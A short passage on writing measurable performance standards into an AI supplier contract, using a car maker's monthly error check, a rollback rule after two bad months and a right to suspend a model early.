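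Remedies for poor performance also need a measurable standard. The Brazilian team would have struggled to prove that a supplier had failed to deliver a high hit rate. The car maker could write its monthly check into the contract and require the supplier to restore the previous version after two months in a row with nine or more errors. A model that is still 98% accurate would have about a 0.4% chance of triggering this rule in a year, while one that had fallen to 95% would have a 45% chance of triggering it in the first two months. Because the rule may take longer than that to catch a worse model, the car maker would also want the right to suspend the model sooner if the errors were dangerous.
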